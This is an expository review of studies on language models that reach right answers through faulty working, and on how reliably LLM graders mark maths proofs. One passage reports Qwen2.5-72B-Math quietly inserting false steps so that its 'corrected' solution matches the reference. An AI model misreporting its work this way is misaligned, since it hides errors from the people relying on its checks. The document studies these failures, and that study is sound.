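For *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), experts in early 2025 marked language models' solutions to problems from IMO shortlists, from which each year's IMO problems are chosen. OpenAI's o3-mini got the right answer on 48.3% of the problems that had a final answer, but only 14.3% of its solutions with right answers were fully correct. For o1 the figures were 30.8% and 12.5%. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 and o1-mini had no fully correct solutions among their right answers. The percentages of fully correct solutions probably come from very small samples, since o3-mini's would fit 2 out of 14 and o1's would fit 1 out of 8.

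Later in 2025, Mang and colleagues tested stronger models on 32 questions that their small model had only ever answered correctly through faulty working. The working was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers chose these questions because they invite shortcuts, so the rates are probably higher than usual.

The largest recent study, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), covers 3,528 solutions by eleven models to problems in maths, physics and chemistry. The problems came from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. A panel of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged solutions that used a guess, a search or a recalled formula in place of the step the problem was meant to test.

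| Solver | Right answers | Share of right answers flagged | Right and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
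| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

A flagged solution isn't always wrong. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The solver took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found the six primes. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But multiplying the primes confirms the answer, and a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the solution is mathematically complete. The study also accepts numerical answers within 5% of the answer key, so some of its "right answers" may be wrong.

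Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel caught only 61% of the shortcuts that experts had found in a sample of solutions. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered sound. If those error rates applied to all the solutions, the panel would flag too many whenever the true rate was below about 30%. The voting rule also favours the three models on the panel, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, in comparisons between solvers. No model judged its own work, so both of the other judges had to flag a panel member's solution, while two votes out of three were enough to flag anyone else's.

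The panel flagged solutions to harder problems more often. In maths, it flagged 0.5% of solutions to easy problems, 38.3% of those to competition problems and 41.3% of those to Humanity's Last Exam problems. These figures include solutions with wrong answers.

Newer versions of a model usually take fewer shortcuts on the same problems. Ren and colleagues used one outside judge for each model family and again calculated the rate across all solutions. It fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8. The gap seems to narrow on any fixed set of problems, but it widens again when benchmark makers move to harder ones.

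The rate also depends on the solver's instructions. On hard maths problems, about 19% of three models' right answers were flagged for faulty working. When Ren and colleagues told the models to avoid shortcuts and to say so if they couldn't solve a problem rigorously, that share fell to about 6%. With these instructions, the models declined 27.3% of the problems, and the share of problems with a right, unflagged solution fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. When Petrov and colleagues asked for much shorter proofs, the share of solutions with both a right answer and complete working fell by a median of 10.9 percentage points.

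### When lucky answers matter

Ren and colleagues' results partly support ranking models by final answers alone, even though some correct answers come from faulty working. If only correct answers with unflagged working count, the bottom six models stay in the same order. The order of the top five, which are within about 4 points of each other on correct answers, changes. GPT-5.5 drops from first to third and Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from fifth to second, though the panel's voting rule may have helped Gemini. A final-answer check is good enough to separate models that are far apart, but a lead of two or three points on hard problems could be due to shortcuts.

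Lucky answers also do little harm when someone samples many solutions and only needs the answer. They matter more for pass@N, a measure that counts a problem as solved if any of $N$ attempts gets the right answer. Suppose a solver can't solve a problem but has a 1% chance of a lucky answer on each attempt. With 256 attempts, its chance of at least one lucky answer is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. In human checks of models from 2024, Wang and colleagues found that faulty working inflated pass@N much more than it inflated results when a scoring model picked one solution.

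Benchmark makers can choose problems whose answers are harder to guess. In *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures*, a 2025 test on 50 problems, Mixtral-8x7B gave four right answers but no correct solutions, and some of the questions could be answered with just "no". MathArena's Apex set, described in *Beyond Benchmarks*, includes only problems that every model tested had failed, which also excludes those whose answers these models could easily guess. Formulas may be harder to guess than whole numbers. Ren and colleagues' panel flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a physics benchmark, and 42% on the maths questions in Humanity's Last Exam, although PHYBench is also very hard.

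*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls large or intricate answers only a partial defence, because they still don't show that the reasoning is right. They also don't stop a model from recalling an answer it saw in training. Preventing that requires new problems.

A correct final answer is not enough when the working matters. A student who cancels the 6s in 16/64 gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the teacher needs to know about the error because the student is likely to get the next fraction wrong. Proof problems have to be graded on the working because the working is the whole solution.

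The working also matters when training a model to reason. Mang and colleagues trained one copy of a small Qwen3 model by rewarding right answers and another by using a grader that scored the whole solution against a marking scheme. They gave each copy 1,024 attempts at every 2024 AIME problem. The first copy produced at least one sound solution for 26.7% of the problems, and the second for 62.6%. Across the study's benchmarks, miracle steps fell from 175 with the first copy to 50 with the second, but mistakes that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the second copy wrote out more of its working.

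This is evidence against Liu and colleagues' view that reading the working adds little in training, but the improvement may have come partly from Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge rather than from reading the working. Gemini wrote the marking schemes, supplied the scores used to train the grader and judged which final solutions were sound, though human checks found no sign that it favoured the second copy's solutions.

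For a better measurement, experts would mark every solution with a correct answer that current models give to a set of new problems. They would record false steps, missing justifications and valid but unintended methods separately, since current studies mix them. Repeating this with each new version of a model would show whether the gap between correct answers and correct working is closing. Ranking the models with and without the faulty solutions would show whether they affect benchmark results. The Open Proof Corpus shows that marking on this scale is manageable. For training, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same amount of compute, one with each kind of reward. Experts would then mark the copies' proofs of new problems without knowing which copy wrote which.

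## Whether a model can grade a problem it cannot solve

If a model could grade solutions to problems it could not solve, cheap models could check the work of expensive ones, and developers could keep using a grader after the models it grades had become better at maths than it was. This seems possible because checking is sometimes much easier than solving. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes much longer than multiplying 83 by 97 to check them. In the extreme case, the proof-checking program Lean can check a formal proof that took mathematicians years to find.

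Informal solutions are harder to check because solvers skip steps. Suppose the problem is to prove that $n^5-n$ is divisible by 30 for every whole number $n$. A solver factors it into $(n-1)n(n+1)(n^2+1)$, points out that the product of three consecutive numbers is always a multiple of 6, and adds that the expression is clearly divisible by 5 too. This is true, but the solver leaves out the reason. If none of the three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 5, then $n$ leaves a remainder of 2 or 3 when divided by 5, so $n^2+1$ is a multiple of 5. The grader has to work this out itself, because a false claim could look just as convincing. For example, the solver could have said that the expression is clearly divisible by 4, but it equals 30 when $n=2$.

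In this example, the missing part takes one line. In an olympiad proof, filling a gap of the same length can be as hard as solving the whole problem. First Proof's referees noticed that solvers often passed quickly over the hardest step.

Rejecting a solution can take less knowledge than accepting one. A grader that can't prove a theorem can still refute a false lemma with a single counterexample, but to accept a solution it must find every step correct. A grader that can't solve the problem should therefore have the most trouble with wrong solutions that contain no obvious mistake.

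### Problems the grader solved and problems it didn't

In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) compared how well models solve problems with how well they grade solutions. They told GPT-4 and GPT-5 to act as maths tutors and gave each model 800 problems from PROCESSBENCH. The model solved each problem in one task and, in a separate task, looked for the first error in a solution it had not written. The table shows how often each model agreed with human experts on where the first error was, or that there was none.

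| Grader and problem set | Problems it solved | Problems it didn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5, GSM8K | 50.2% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4, MATH | 61.5% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5, MATH | 70.5% | 24.6% |

These large gaps may not come from the grader's ability to solve the problems. Both graders accepted 73% to 97% of the correct solutions, but correctly named the step with the error in only 5% to 10% of the flawed ones. Problems that GPT-5 can solve are probably easier, so more of the solutions to them are correct, and a grader that does well only on correct solutions will score higher on them. On MATH, this would explain GPT-5's whole gap if about 79% of the solutions to the problems it solved were correct, compared with about 22% of the solutions to the others. The actual difference between these shares may be smaller, which would mean that being able to solve the problem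 did help, but Zhang and colleagues didn't match the two groups for the share of flawed solutions.

GPT-5 also solved only 30.5% of the MATH problems by the study's count, which is oddly low for a model that got 29 of 32 questions right in Mang and colleagues' test. The answer check may have rejected correct answers and so counted problems GPT-5 can solve as unsolved.

Two of the study's cases show a grader finding a real error but assigning it to the wrong step. In one, the solver is computing $\tan 315^\circ$ and claims that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant, which is the wrong way round. The experts put this error in step 2, while GPT-4 described the same error but put it in step 3. PROCESSBENCH numbers steps from 0, so GPT-4 may have counted from 1. If this happened often, it would help explain the very low scores on flawed solutions.

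In the other case, GPT-4 and the experts identified different mistakes, so the disagreement can't be a numbering slip. The problem is about how many good days someone has left in a month. GPT-4 objected to step 5, where the solver counts three good days in the sequence "good, neutral, good". The experts placed the first error at step 2, where the solver works out that six days are left and bases the rest of the solution on that number. A student who fixed only the mistake GPT-4 found would still have the wrong approach.

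GPT-4 also correctly graded solutions to some problems it had failed to solve. One problem was to find $1/a+1/b$ given $a+b=7$ and $a^3+b^3=42$. The solution uses the identity for a sum of cubes to get $ab=43/3$, and then calculates $1/a+1/b=(a+b)/ab=21/43$. A grader can check each step without having thought of using the identity. But this solution was correct, so a grader that never reported an error would also have graded it correctly.

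### Comparing two solutions

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, gave graders two solutions to the same problem and asked whether both, one or neither was right. The best grader, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 90% of the time on GSM8K and 61% on MATH. The researchers conclude that difficult problems are also difficult to judge.

The four best graders recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both solutions were right, and did worst when both were wrong. Easy problems produce more pairs in which both are right, which suggests that the mix of pairs explains part of the effect of difficulty. When exactly one solution was right, difficulty mattered much less. On these pairs, Llama 3.1 70B scored 78% on GSM8K and 72% on MATH, and five of the eight graders did better on MATH, the harder benchmark. A correct solution next to a wrong one may work a little like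 a reference solution, because the grader can look for where the two differ.

The graders also favoured the stronger solver. When the right answer came from the weaker of the two, their accuracy was often below 20%. Stephan and colleagues could predict 70% to 75% of verdicts from stylistic features, such as patterns of nouns and verbs, so the graders may have relied partly on how competent a solution looked. Another possible reason is that problems only the weaker solver gets right contain something that misleads strong models, including the grader.

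The study found that, if only the right answer matters, it is better to have the grader solve the problem too and take a majority vote of the three answers than to have it grade.

### Grading with and without a correct answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a model's grading depends on its ability to solve the problem itself. The researchers collected 1,200 responses by six models to 200 questions. Forty of the questions were on maths and reasoning, and 160 were on business and finance, many of which needed calculations. Three analysts labelled each response, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear majority. The models then graded the responses with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written one. The table shows the models' agreement with the analysts, measured by Cohen's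 kappa.

| Grader | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| | No | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| | No | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| | No | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Without a human reference, all three graders did much worse on questions they couldn't answer. Most of this drop seems to come from the grader not knowing the answer, because the drop is small or absent in the human-reference column, which covers the same responses. Part of it could be an artefact, since kappa depends on the share of correct responses, which probably differs between the questions a grader could answer and those it couldn't. The analysts had the same human references when they labelled the responses, which probably raised the figures in the human-reference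 column somewhat.

A grader's own answer helps little when it is wrong, and can mislead the grader. The 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench came with reference answers by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of these answers were wrong or inconsistent. One question is to find the area of the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(3,3)$. The area is 3, but GPT-4 lost a minus sign, got 0 and concluded that the points lie on a line, so a grader that relied on this reference would reject every correct answer.

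The small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed more closely with the analysts when given good references than GPT-4o did when given references written by a model. This fits Grayzel's finding that cheap models can match expensive ones at pass-or-fail grading when all have a reference solution.

### Finding the error with the solution in view

A reference helps less when the grader has to locate an error as well as notice that there is one. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested this on 1,002 attempts at school word problems (VtG) and 2,077 solutions to harder problems from MATH (the PRM800K test set). Every solution contained an error, so the grader only had to find the first wrong step. The table shows how often it identified that exact step.

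| Grader | VtG, no reference | VtG, reference | VtG, corrected version | PRM800K, no reference | PRM800K, reference | PRM800K, corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

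Random guessing would score 18% on VtG and 10% on PRM800K. The reference usually helped, but the best grader still missed more than a third of the errors in school problems. Wrong labels may account for some of the misses on PRM800K.

The reference solution is often hard to line up with the student's work. In one example, the student takes six steps and introduces an unknown $x$, while the reference reaches the answer directly in three. They share no intermediate values until the student's fourth step. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each grader first rewrite the student's solution, using the reference to correct it while changing as little as possible. Comparing the original with this corrected version helped most graders find the error.

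It made Qwen2.5-72B-Math worse. This model often left the student's first error in place and then added false steps so that the final answer matched the reference. These unreported changes removed the difference that the grader was supposed to look for. In one such case, the model could solve the problem on its own, including the step that the student got wrong.

Across all six models, whether a grader could solve a problem barely predicted whether it would find the error. This seems to contradict Krumdick and colleagues' findings, but the tasks differ. A grader that has the right answer can tell that a solution with a different answer is wrong, and graders in this test already had that information. The pooled results also include gradings with a reference, where the grader's own ability should matter less. Being able to solve a problem probably helps a grader more with deciding whether a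 solution is wrong than with finding the error.

Models don't always follow a reference answer that conflicts with their own. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct answers in four question-answering datasets with different ones and told models to grade against the replacements. Even strong models often failed to do so. The study didn't cover worked maths solutions, but a model that strongly favours its own wrong answer could disregard a correct reference in the same way.

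### Planted errors in olympiad proofs

Ospanov and colleagues tested whether a reference solution and marking scheme are enough for olympiad proofs. Their benchmark, Trojan-Bench, has 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers didn't collect flawed solutions but made them from correct ones:

1. They matched each part of the reference solution to the line of the marking scheme that gives points for it.
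2. They drew a target mark at random.
3. They planted errors in the parts whose points the solution had to lose, with heavier deductions for errors in fundamental steps.
4. Two experts marked the results independently, then agreed on a final mark.

The most common planted error was a logical gap (27 cases), followed by a misapplied theorem (18) and a conceptual error such as a wrong construction (12). Only eight were slips in calculation.

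In blind grading, no model's QWK was higher than 0.53. With the reference and scheme, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest, at 0.69, when the researchers averaged 16 marks for each solution. With only 48 solutions, the difference between this and the two experts' 0.76 could be due to chance, but most graders were much further behind. The table shows the QWK of each grader's most frequent mark in 16 attempts.

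| Grader | Blind | Reference and scheme |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.25 | 0.06 |

None of the graders is as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better.

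The extra material made four of these graders worse. One problem is about sharing out cupcakes arranged in a circle. The correct proof links people to stretches of neighbouring cupcakes and then applies Hall's theorem, a result about when everyone can be matched to something they want. One planted version links people to single cupcakes instead, which makes the rest of the proof meaningless, and the experts gave it 0.

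In blind grading, Kimi-K2.5 called the construction a fundamental misunderstanding and gave an average mark of 0.69. With the reference and scheme, it gave the same solution 7 out of 7 in every attempt. The scheme awards points for defining a graph, applying Hall's theorem and reducing the problem to a smaller one, and the flawed solution appears to do all three. GPT-5-mini identified the bad definition and withheld the points for it, but still gave partial credit for later steps that depended on it.

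A marking scheme can therefore lead a grader to look for the expected steps without checking whether they are correct. Most graders in the study marked too high when they had the scheme, GPT-5 by about one point on average and Kimi-K2.5 by about two. Ma and colleagues found the opposite on ProofBench, where o3's tendency to mark too high almost disappeared once it had both documents. Many of Trojan-Bench's solutions still follow the outline of a correct proof, so a grader that only ticks off the expected steps gives them too many points.

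### How the bandit-based grader chooses a mark

Ospanov and colleagues built MABGrader to counter this generosity. For each mark from 0 to 7, a model writes the best case it can for giving the solution that mark. The same model, with a different prompt, then rates how fair each case is from 1 to 5, and the program converts this rating to a number between 0 and 1.

The program has to decide which cases are worth rating again. It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each mark is one machine. After rating every mark once, the program always picks the mark $g$ with the highest value of

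$$\hat\mu_g + 0.25\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_g$ is the mark's average rating so far, $N_g$ is the number of ratings it has had, and $t$ is the current round. The second term is a bonus for marks with few ratings. In round 12, a mark with four ratings gets a bonus of 0.28 and a mark with one rating gets 0.56. The program therefore uses most of its ratings on marks with high averages but can return to one with a slightly lower average. It stops after 16 ratings.

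Telling a model to argue for a low mark makes it look for reasons to give one. On another version of the cupcake proof, Gemini 3 Pro's most common mark was 6, although the experts gave 0. When the same model had to argue for 0, its argument was that a valid theorem earns nothing when applied to a meaningless graph, and MABGrader selected 0.

The method raised Gemini 3 Pro's QWK from 0.45 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.30 to 0.57, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's only from 0.64 to 0.66. Most of the improvement seems to come from arguing for every mark, because Qwen3.5-27B still reached 0.56 when the researchers dropped the bandit rule and had it rate every case five times. With the bandit rule, it got about the same result from 16 ratings instead of 40.

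Part of the improvement may come from MABGrader's rule of breaking ties in favour of the lower mark. For one solution with an algebraic error, the model gave full ratings both to the argument for 5 points and to the argument for 7, which was that the error was a slip of the pen. The rule selected 5, which happened to be right. MABGrader also needs a reference solution and marking scheme, so it can't help with a problem that nobody has solved.

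### Why planted errors look harder to grade

The same grader can score much lower on Trojan-Bench than on naturally occurring errors. With its reasoning mode off and both documents available, Qwen3.5-27B had a QWK of 0.36 on Trojan-Bench and 0.80 on the model-written proofs of ProofBench. In blind grading, it scored −0.11 and 0.49 respectively.

QWK may explain part of the difference, because the same errors give a higher QWK when the true marks are more spread out. Suppose a grader's average squared error is 4 on two sets of solutions, and its marks have the same distribution as the true marks in each set. If the marks are spread evenly from 0 to 7, its QWK is $1-4/10.5\approx0.62$. If half the solutions get 0 and half get 7, it is $1-4/24.5\approx0.84$. Natural solutions tend to get very high or very low marks, while Trojan-Bench's researchers drew their target marks at random.

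But the spread of marks can't explain everything, because Qwen3.5-27B's errors were also larger in points on Trojan-Bench, with a root-mean-square error of 2.98, compared with 1.81 on ProofBench. Experts agreed with each other to within one point about equally often on both sets, so the planted errors seem to make grading harder for models but not for people.

One likely reason is that the text around a planted error comes from a correct proof, so the error may be the only fault in a solution that otherwise has the right structure and vocabulary. Graders that partly judge by appearance, as those in Stephan and colleagues' study seemed to, would do badly on such solutions. A solver that goes wrong on its own often makes several mistakes or never reaches the key idea, so a grader that misses one fault can still catch another.

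Planted errors still have something in common with natural ones. After Ospanov and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on flawed proofs that Claude Opus 4.6 had made in a similar way, the model's QWK on ProofBench rose from 0.70 to 0.79. Its average overmarking also fell from 1.11 points to 0.15, so it may mainly have learned to mark more strictly.

To find out how much planting errors affects grading, researchers could have the same graders mark solutions with natural errors and solutions with planted errors to the same problems. They would match the two groups by mark and length, and experts would mark all the solutions without knowing which errors were planted. Petrov and colleagues already have expert marks for AI solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, but many of those solutions earned almost no marks, so newer models would have to supply more solutions with middling marks. A third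 group, with errors planted in correct proofs written by models, would show whether the polish of the reference solutions misleads graders.

Researchers could also use the same solutions to test whether a model's grading depends on its ability to solve the problem. Each grader would attempt every problem several times, then grade equal numbers of correct and flawed solutions, both for the problems it could solve and for those it couldn't. Having other models grade the same solutions would show whether a solution is hard for every model to grade or only for those that can't solve the problem.

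## Why graders pass derivations that are wrong

A grader may miss an error under one prompt that it can find under another. Naik and colleagues showed this in 2026 with GPT-OSS-120B, a small open-weight model. Given a set of differently worded prompts, it found almost every error in a sample of flawed olympiad proofs, including errors it missed with an ordinary prompt. The small models in the study differed from the frontier models mainly in how often they passed wrong proofs. On average, they passed wrong proofs 13.3 percentage points more often, but failed correct proofs only 1.1 points more often.

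To find out why a grader passed a wrong derivation, researchers can change one thing, such as the prompt or a note attached to the solution, and see whether the verdict changes. This is more informative than reading the grader's explanation, which is where they usually look for the cause. The explanation can mislead them because a model can write a convincing one that has little to do with how it reached its verdict.

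### Repeating the solver's mistake

Naik and colleagues describe two cases in which GPT-OSS-120B passed an incorrect proof in blind grading. In the first, the proof combines inequalities invalidly. The grader repeated this step in its own reasoning and called it valid without testing it.

A step like this is easy to copy because it looks like ordinary algebra. Dekoninck and colleagues give an example by DeepSeek-R1, which was trying to show that a sum is at least 2. It had already reached this line, in which the sums run over the pairs $ab$, $bc$ and $ca$:

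$$\sum \frac{a+b}{a+b+1} \ge 3 - \frac{1}{3}\sum \frac{1}{\sqrt[3]{ab}}$$

DeepSeek-R1 then replaced the last sum with 3 and concluded that the left side is at least $3-1=2$. That works only if the last sum is at most 3, but if the three numbers multiply to 1, for instance, the sum is at least 3. With $a=8$, $b=1$ and $c=1/8$ it is 3.5, so the argument shows only that the left side is at least 1.83. The left side is about 2.32 for these numbers, so a grader has to test the step to find the error, because the conclusion still holds.

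Naik and colleagues also studied false passes by models other than GPT-OSS-120B, and report that this failure is common in all of them.

GPT-OSS-120B caught the error in the first proof when a different prompt told it to identify the premises of each claim and check whether the conclusion follows from them. So the model could find the mistake, but the ordinary prompt didn't get it to check. One plausible reason it copied the step is that a language model writes each line based on the text before it, and the solver's derivation strongly suggests the next line. Naik and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

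### Supplying the missing argument

In the second example, the proof didn't cover every case it needed to, and the missing part was central to the argument. GPT-OSS-120B made up a justification for the missing part and passed the proof without reporting the gap.

A grader can pass an incomplete proof because it fills in the missing step itself. Suppose the problem is to prove that a square number always leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4. The solver writes that if $n=2k$ then $n^2=4k^2$, which leaves 0, and declares the proof finished. While checking this, the grader adds that if $n=2k+1$ then $n^2=4(k^2+k)+1$, which leaves 1. The grader now has a complete proof and passes the solution, although the solver proved only the even case.

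Graders have to fill some gaps, because every proof written for people leaves out routine steps. They go wrong when they fill a gap without checking whether the solver was entitled to leave it. One of Naik and colleagues' prompts uses this tendency to fill gaps by telling the grader to repair the proof and then reject it if it needed a repair. With this prompt, GPT-OSS-120B reported that the case analysis was incomplete.

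*LogicGraph* (2026) describes a similar failure on a logic puzzle. To conclude that a system was "controlled", QwQ-32B needed two facts and the numbered rule in the puzzle that connected them. It stated the facts but left out the rule. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language models used as graders accepted it. A teacher might also excuse the omission, since the puzzle stated the rule. Whether accepting the step counts as a false pass depends on how complete the solution had to be.

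When a grader makes an unreported repair, its reasoning contains an argument that the solution lacks, which anyone can confirm by comparing the two texts. This is firmer evidence than an explanation written after the verdict, but it doesn't show whether the grader detected the gap but didn't penalise it, or failed to distinguish its own steps from the solver's.

### Following an answer or a reviewer

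A wrong answer can also mislead a grader that solves the problem correctly on its own, as Lianmin Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported of GPT-4 in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They had GPT-4 compare two models' answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 judgements. A judgement counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

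| What GPT-4 had to do | Failures out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Compare the answers | 14 |
| Solve the problem itself, then compare | 6 |
| Compare the answers with its own, which it had written separately | 3 |

With the second prompt, GPT-4 sometimes made the same mistake as the answer it was shown, when it was meant to solve the problem itself. With the third, it solved the problem before it saw either answer. Twenty judgements are too few to show a real difference between 6 failures and 3, but the drop from 14 to 3 is too large to be chance.

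The remedy worked less well in a later test by Krumdick and colleagues (2025). On questions the grader could answer, seeing its own answer helped GPT-4o only slightly and made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate. Newer models may be harder to mislead with a wrong answer, or the two sets of questions may differ too much to compare.

The best recent evidence that a grader can abandon a correct verdict comes from outside maths. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four graders on whether an AI agent had completed tasks such as moving a database or fixing software. The graders could run code and inspect the results. Each graded every task three times without a note and three times with one, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts. According to the note, which always contradicted the grader's first verdict, a domain expert had already reviewed the work.

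The note reversed up to 40% of a grader's correct verdicts. Even a note from a reviewer who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about 10%. The researchers changed nothing else, so the note must have caused most of these reversals.

How the note caused these reversals is less certain. Brown and colleagues had another model compare the graders' records with and without the note. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, that model attributed 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals to over-trust, meaning the grader investigated, wrote down the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two Claude models also deferred more often when they investigated for longer, while the two open-weight graders did so less often.

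These results don't show how often a solver's wrong answer has the same effect in maths. The note came from a supposed reviewer, and on four of the five sets of tasks it was easier to persuade graders to fail good work than to pass bad work. Researchers could measure the effect in maths by giving graders the same flawed solution with and without its final answer.

### QEDBench

Most of the detailed cases of false passes on university maths come from *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Its 272 proof problems cover ten subjects, from analysis to graph theory, and range from upper-undergraduate to early graduate level. Five models each wrote a proof for every problem: OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

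Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. They could give 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and a proof needed at least 0.9 to pass. A 0.9 allows one small oversight, such as a missing edge case, while a 0.75 means the proof contains an actual but minor and isolated mistake. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

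Seven models then marked the same proofs with two marking schemes for each problem. The expert scheme allows standard graduate theorems and lets solvers skip steps that are trivial to a specialist. The course scheme is stricter and takes off marks for advanced theorems used without proof. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the schemes, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and the experts revised them.

With the expert scheme, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. The published figures imply that about one in six of GPT-5.2 Pro's passes was wrong. The table shows the results for all seven graders with the course scheme.

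| Grader | Wrong proofs passed | Correct proofs failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% |

A grader's overall pass rate doesn't show these mistakes. With the expert scheme, DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all proofs, closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other grader. But it passed 39.6% of the wrong proofs and failed 12.3% of the correct ones, and these mistakes partly cancelled out in the overall rate.

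Gonzalez and colleagues compare their results with those of *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which describes an "agreeableness bias" in graders. The graders in that study recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If most outputs were valid, such graders would have high raw agreement even though they accepted most of the invalid ones. The study mainly tested feedback on school students' computer programs, so its rates don't carry over to maths.

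The rate of false passes also depends heavily on how the test works. In Naik and colleagues' test on olympiad proofs, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort passed only about 5% of the wrong proofs, although it failed at least 14% of the correct ones. Naik's graders wrote an analysis before giving a verdict, while QEDBench's graders had to return only a number and explained it only in response to a second prompt. Having to give the mark first may have hurt models such as Llama 4 Maverick that don't reason internally before they answer. The problems also differ, and some of QEDBench's false passes may be near misses, where the experts gave 0.75 and the grader 0.9.

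Explanations also tell us less when the model gives the mark first. If it has already given a proof 0.9, it will probably look for merits to justify the mark, and its explanation may not describe anything that affected the mark.

In some of Gonzalez and colleagues' tests, the graders could write an analysis as well as a decision. They often described a serious flaw and still gave the proof a pass or an overly generous mark, but the paper gives no count of these cases. In one analysis problem, the solver had to construct a function that belongs to the space $L^p$ but to no other $L^q$. (A function belongs to $L^q$ if the integral of its absolute value to the power $q$ is finite.) GPT-5.2 Pro pointed out that the solver's function also belongs to $L^q$ for every $q$ below $p$, which the problem rules out, but gave the solution 0.5 for partial progress. This isn't a false pass, but it shows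 that a grader can find an error and still give it too little weight.

The experts' marks have faults too. One problem asked for a symmetric Venn diagram made of convex polygons, which can't exist for larger numbers of sets. The expert who marked Claude Sonnet 4.5's construction wrote that it was wrong, but gave it 0.75, a mark meant for proofs that are nearly right.

### Whether a stricter marking scheme helps

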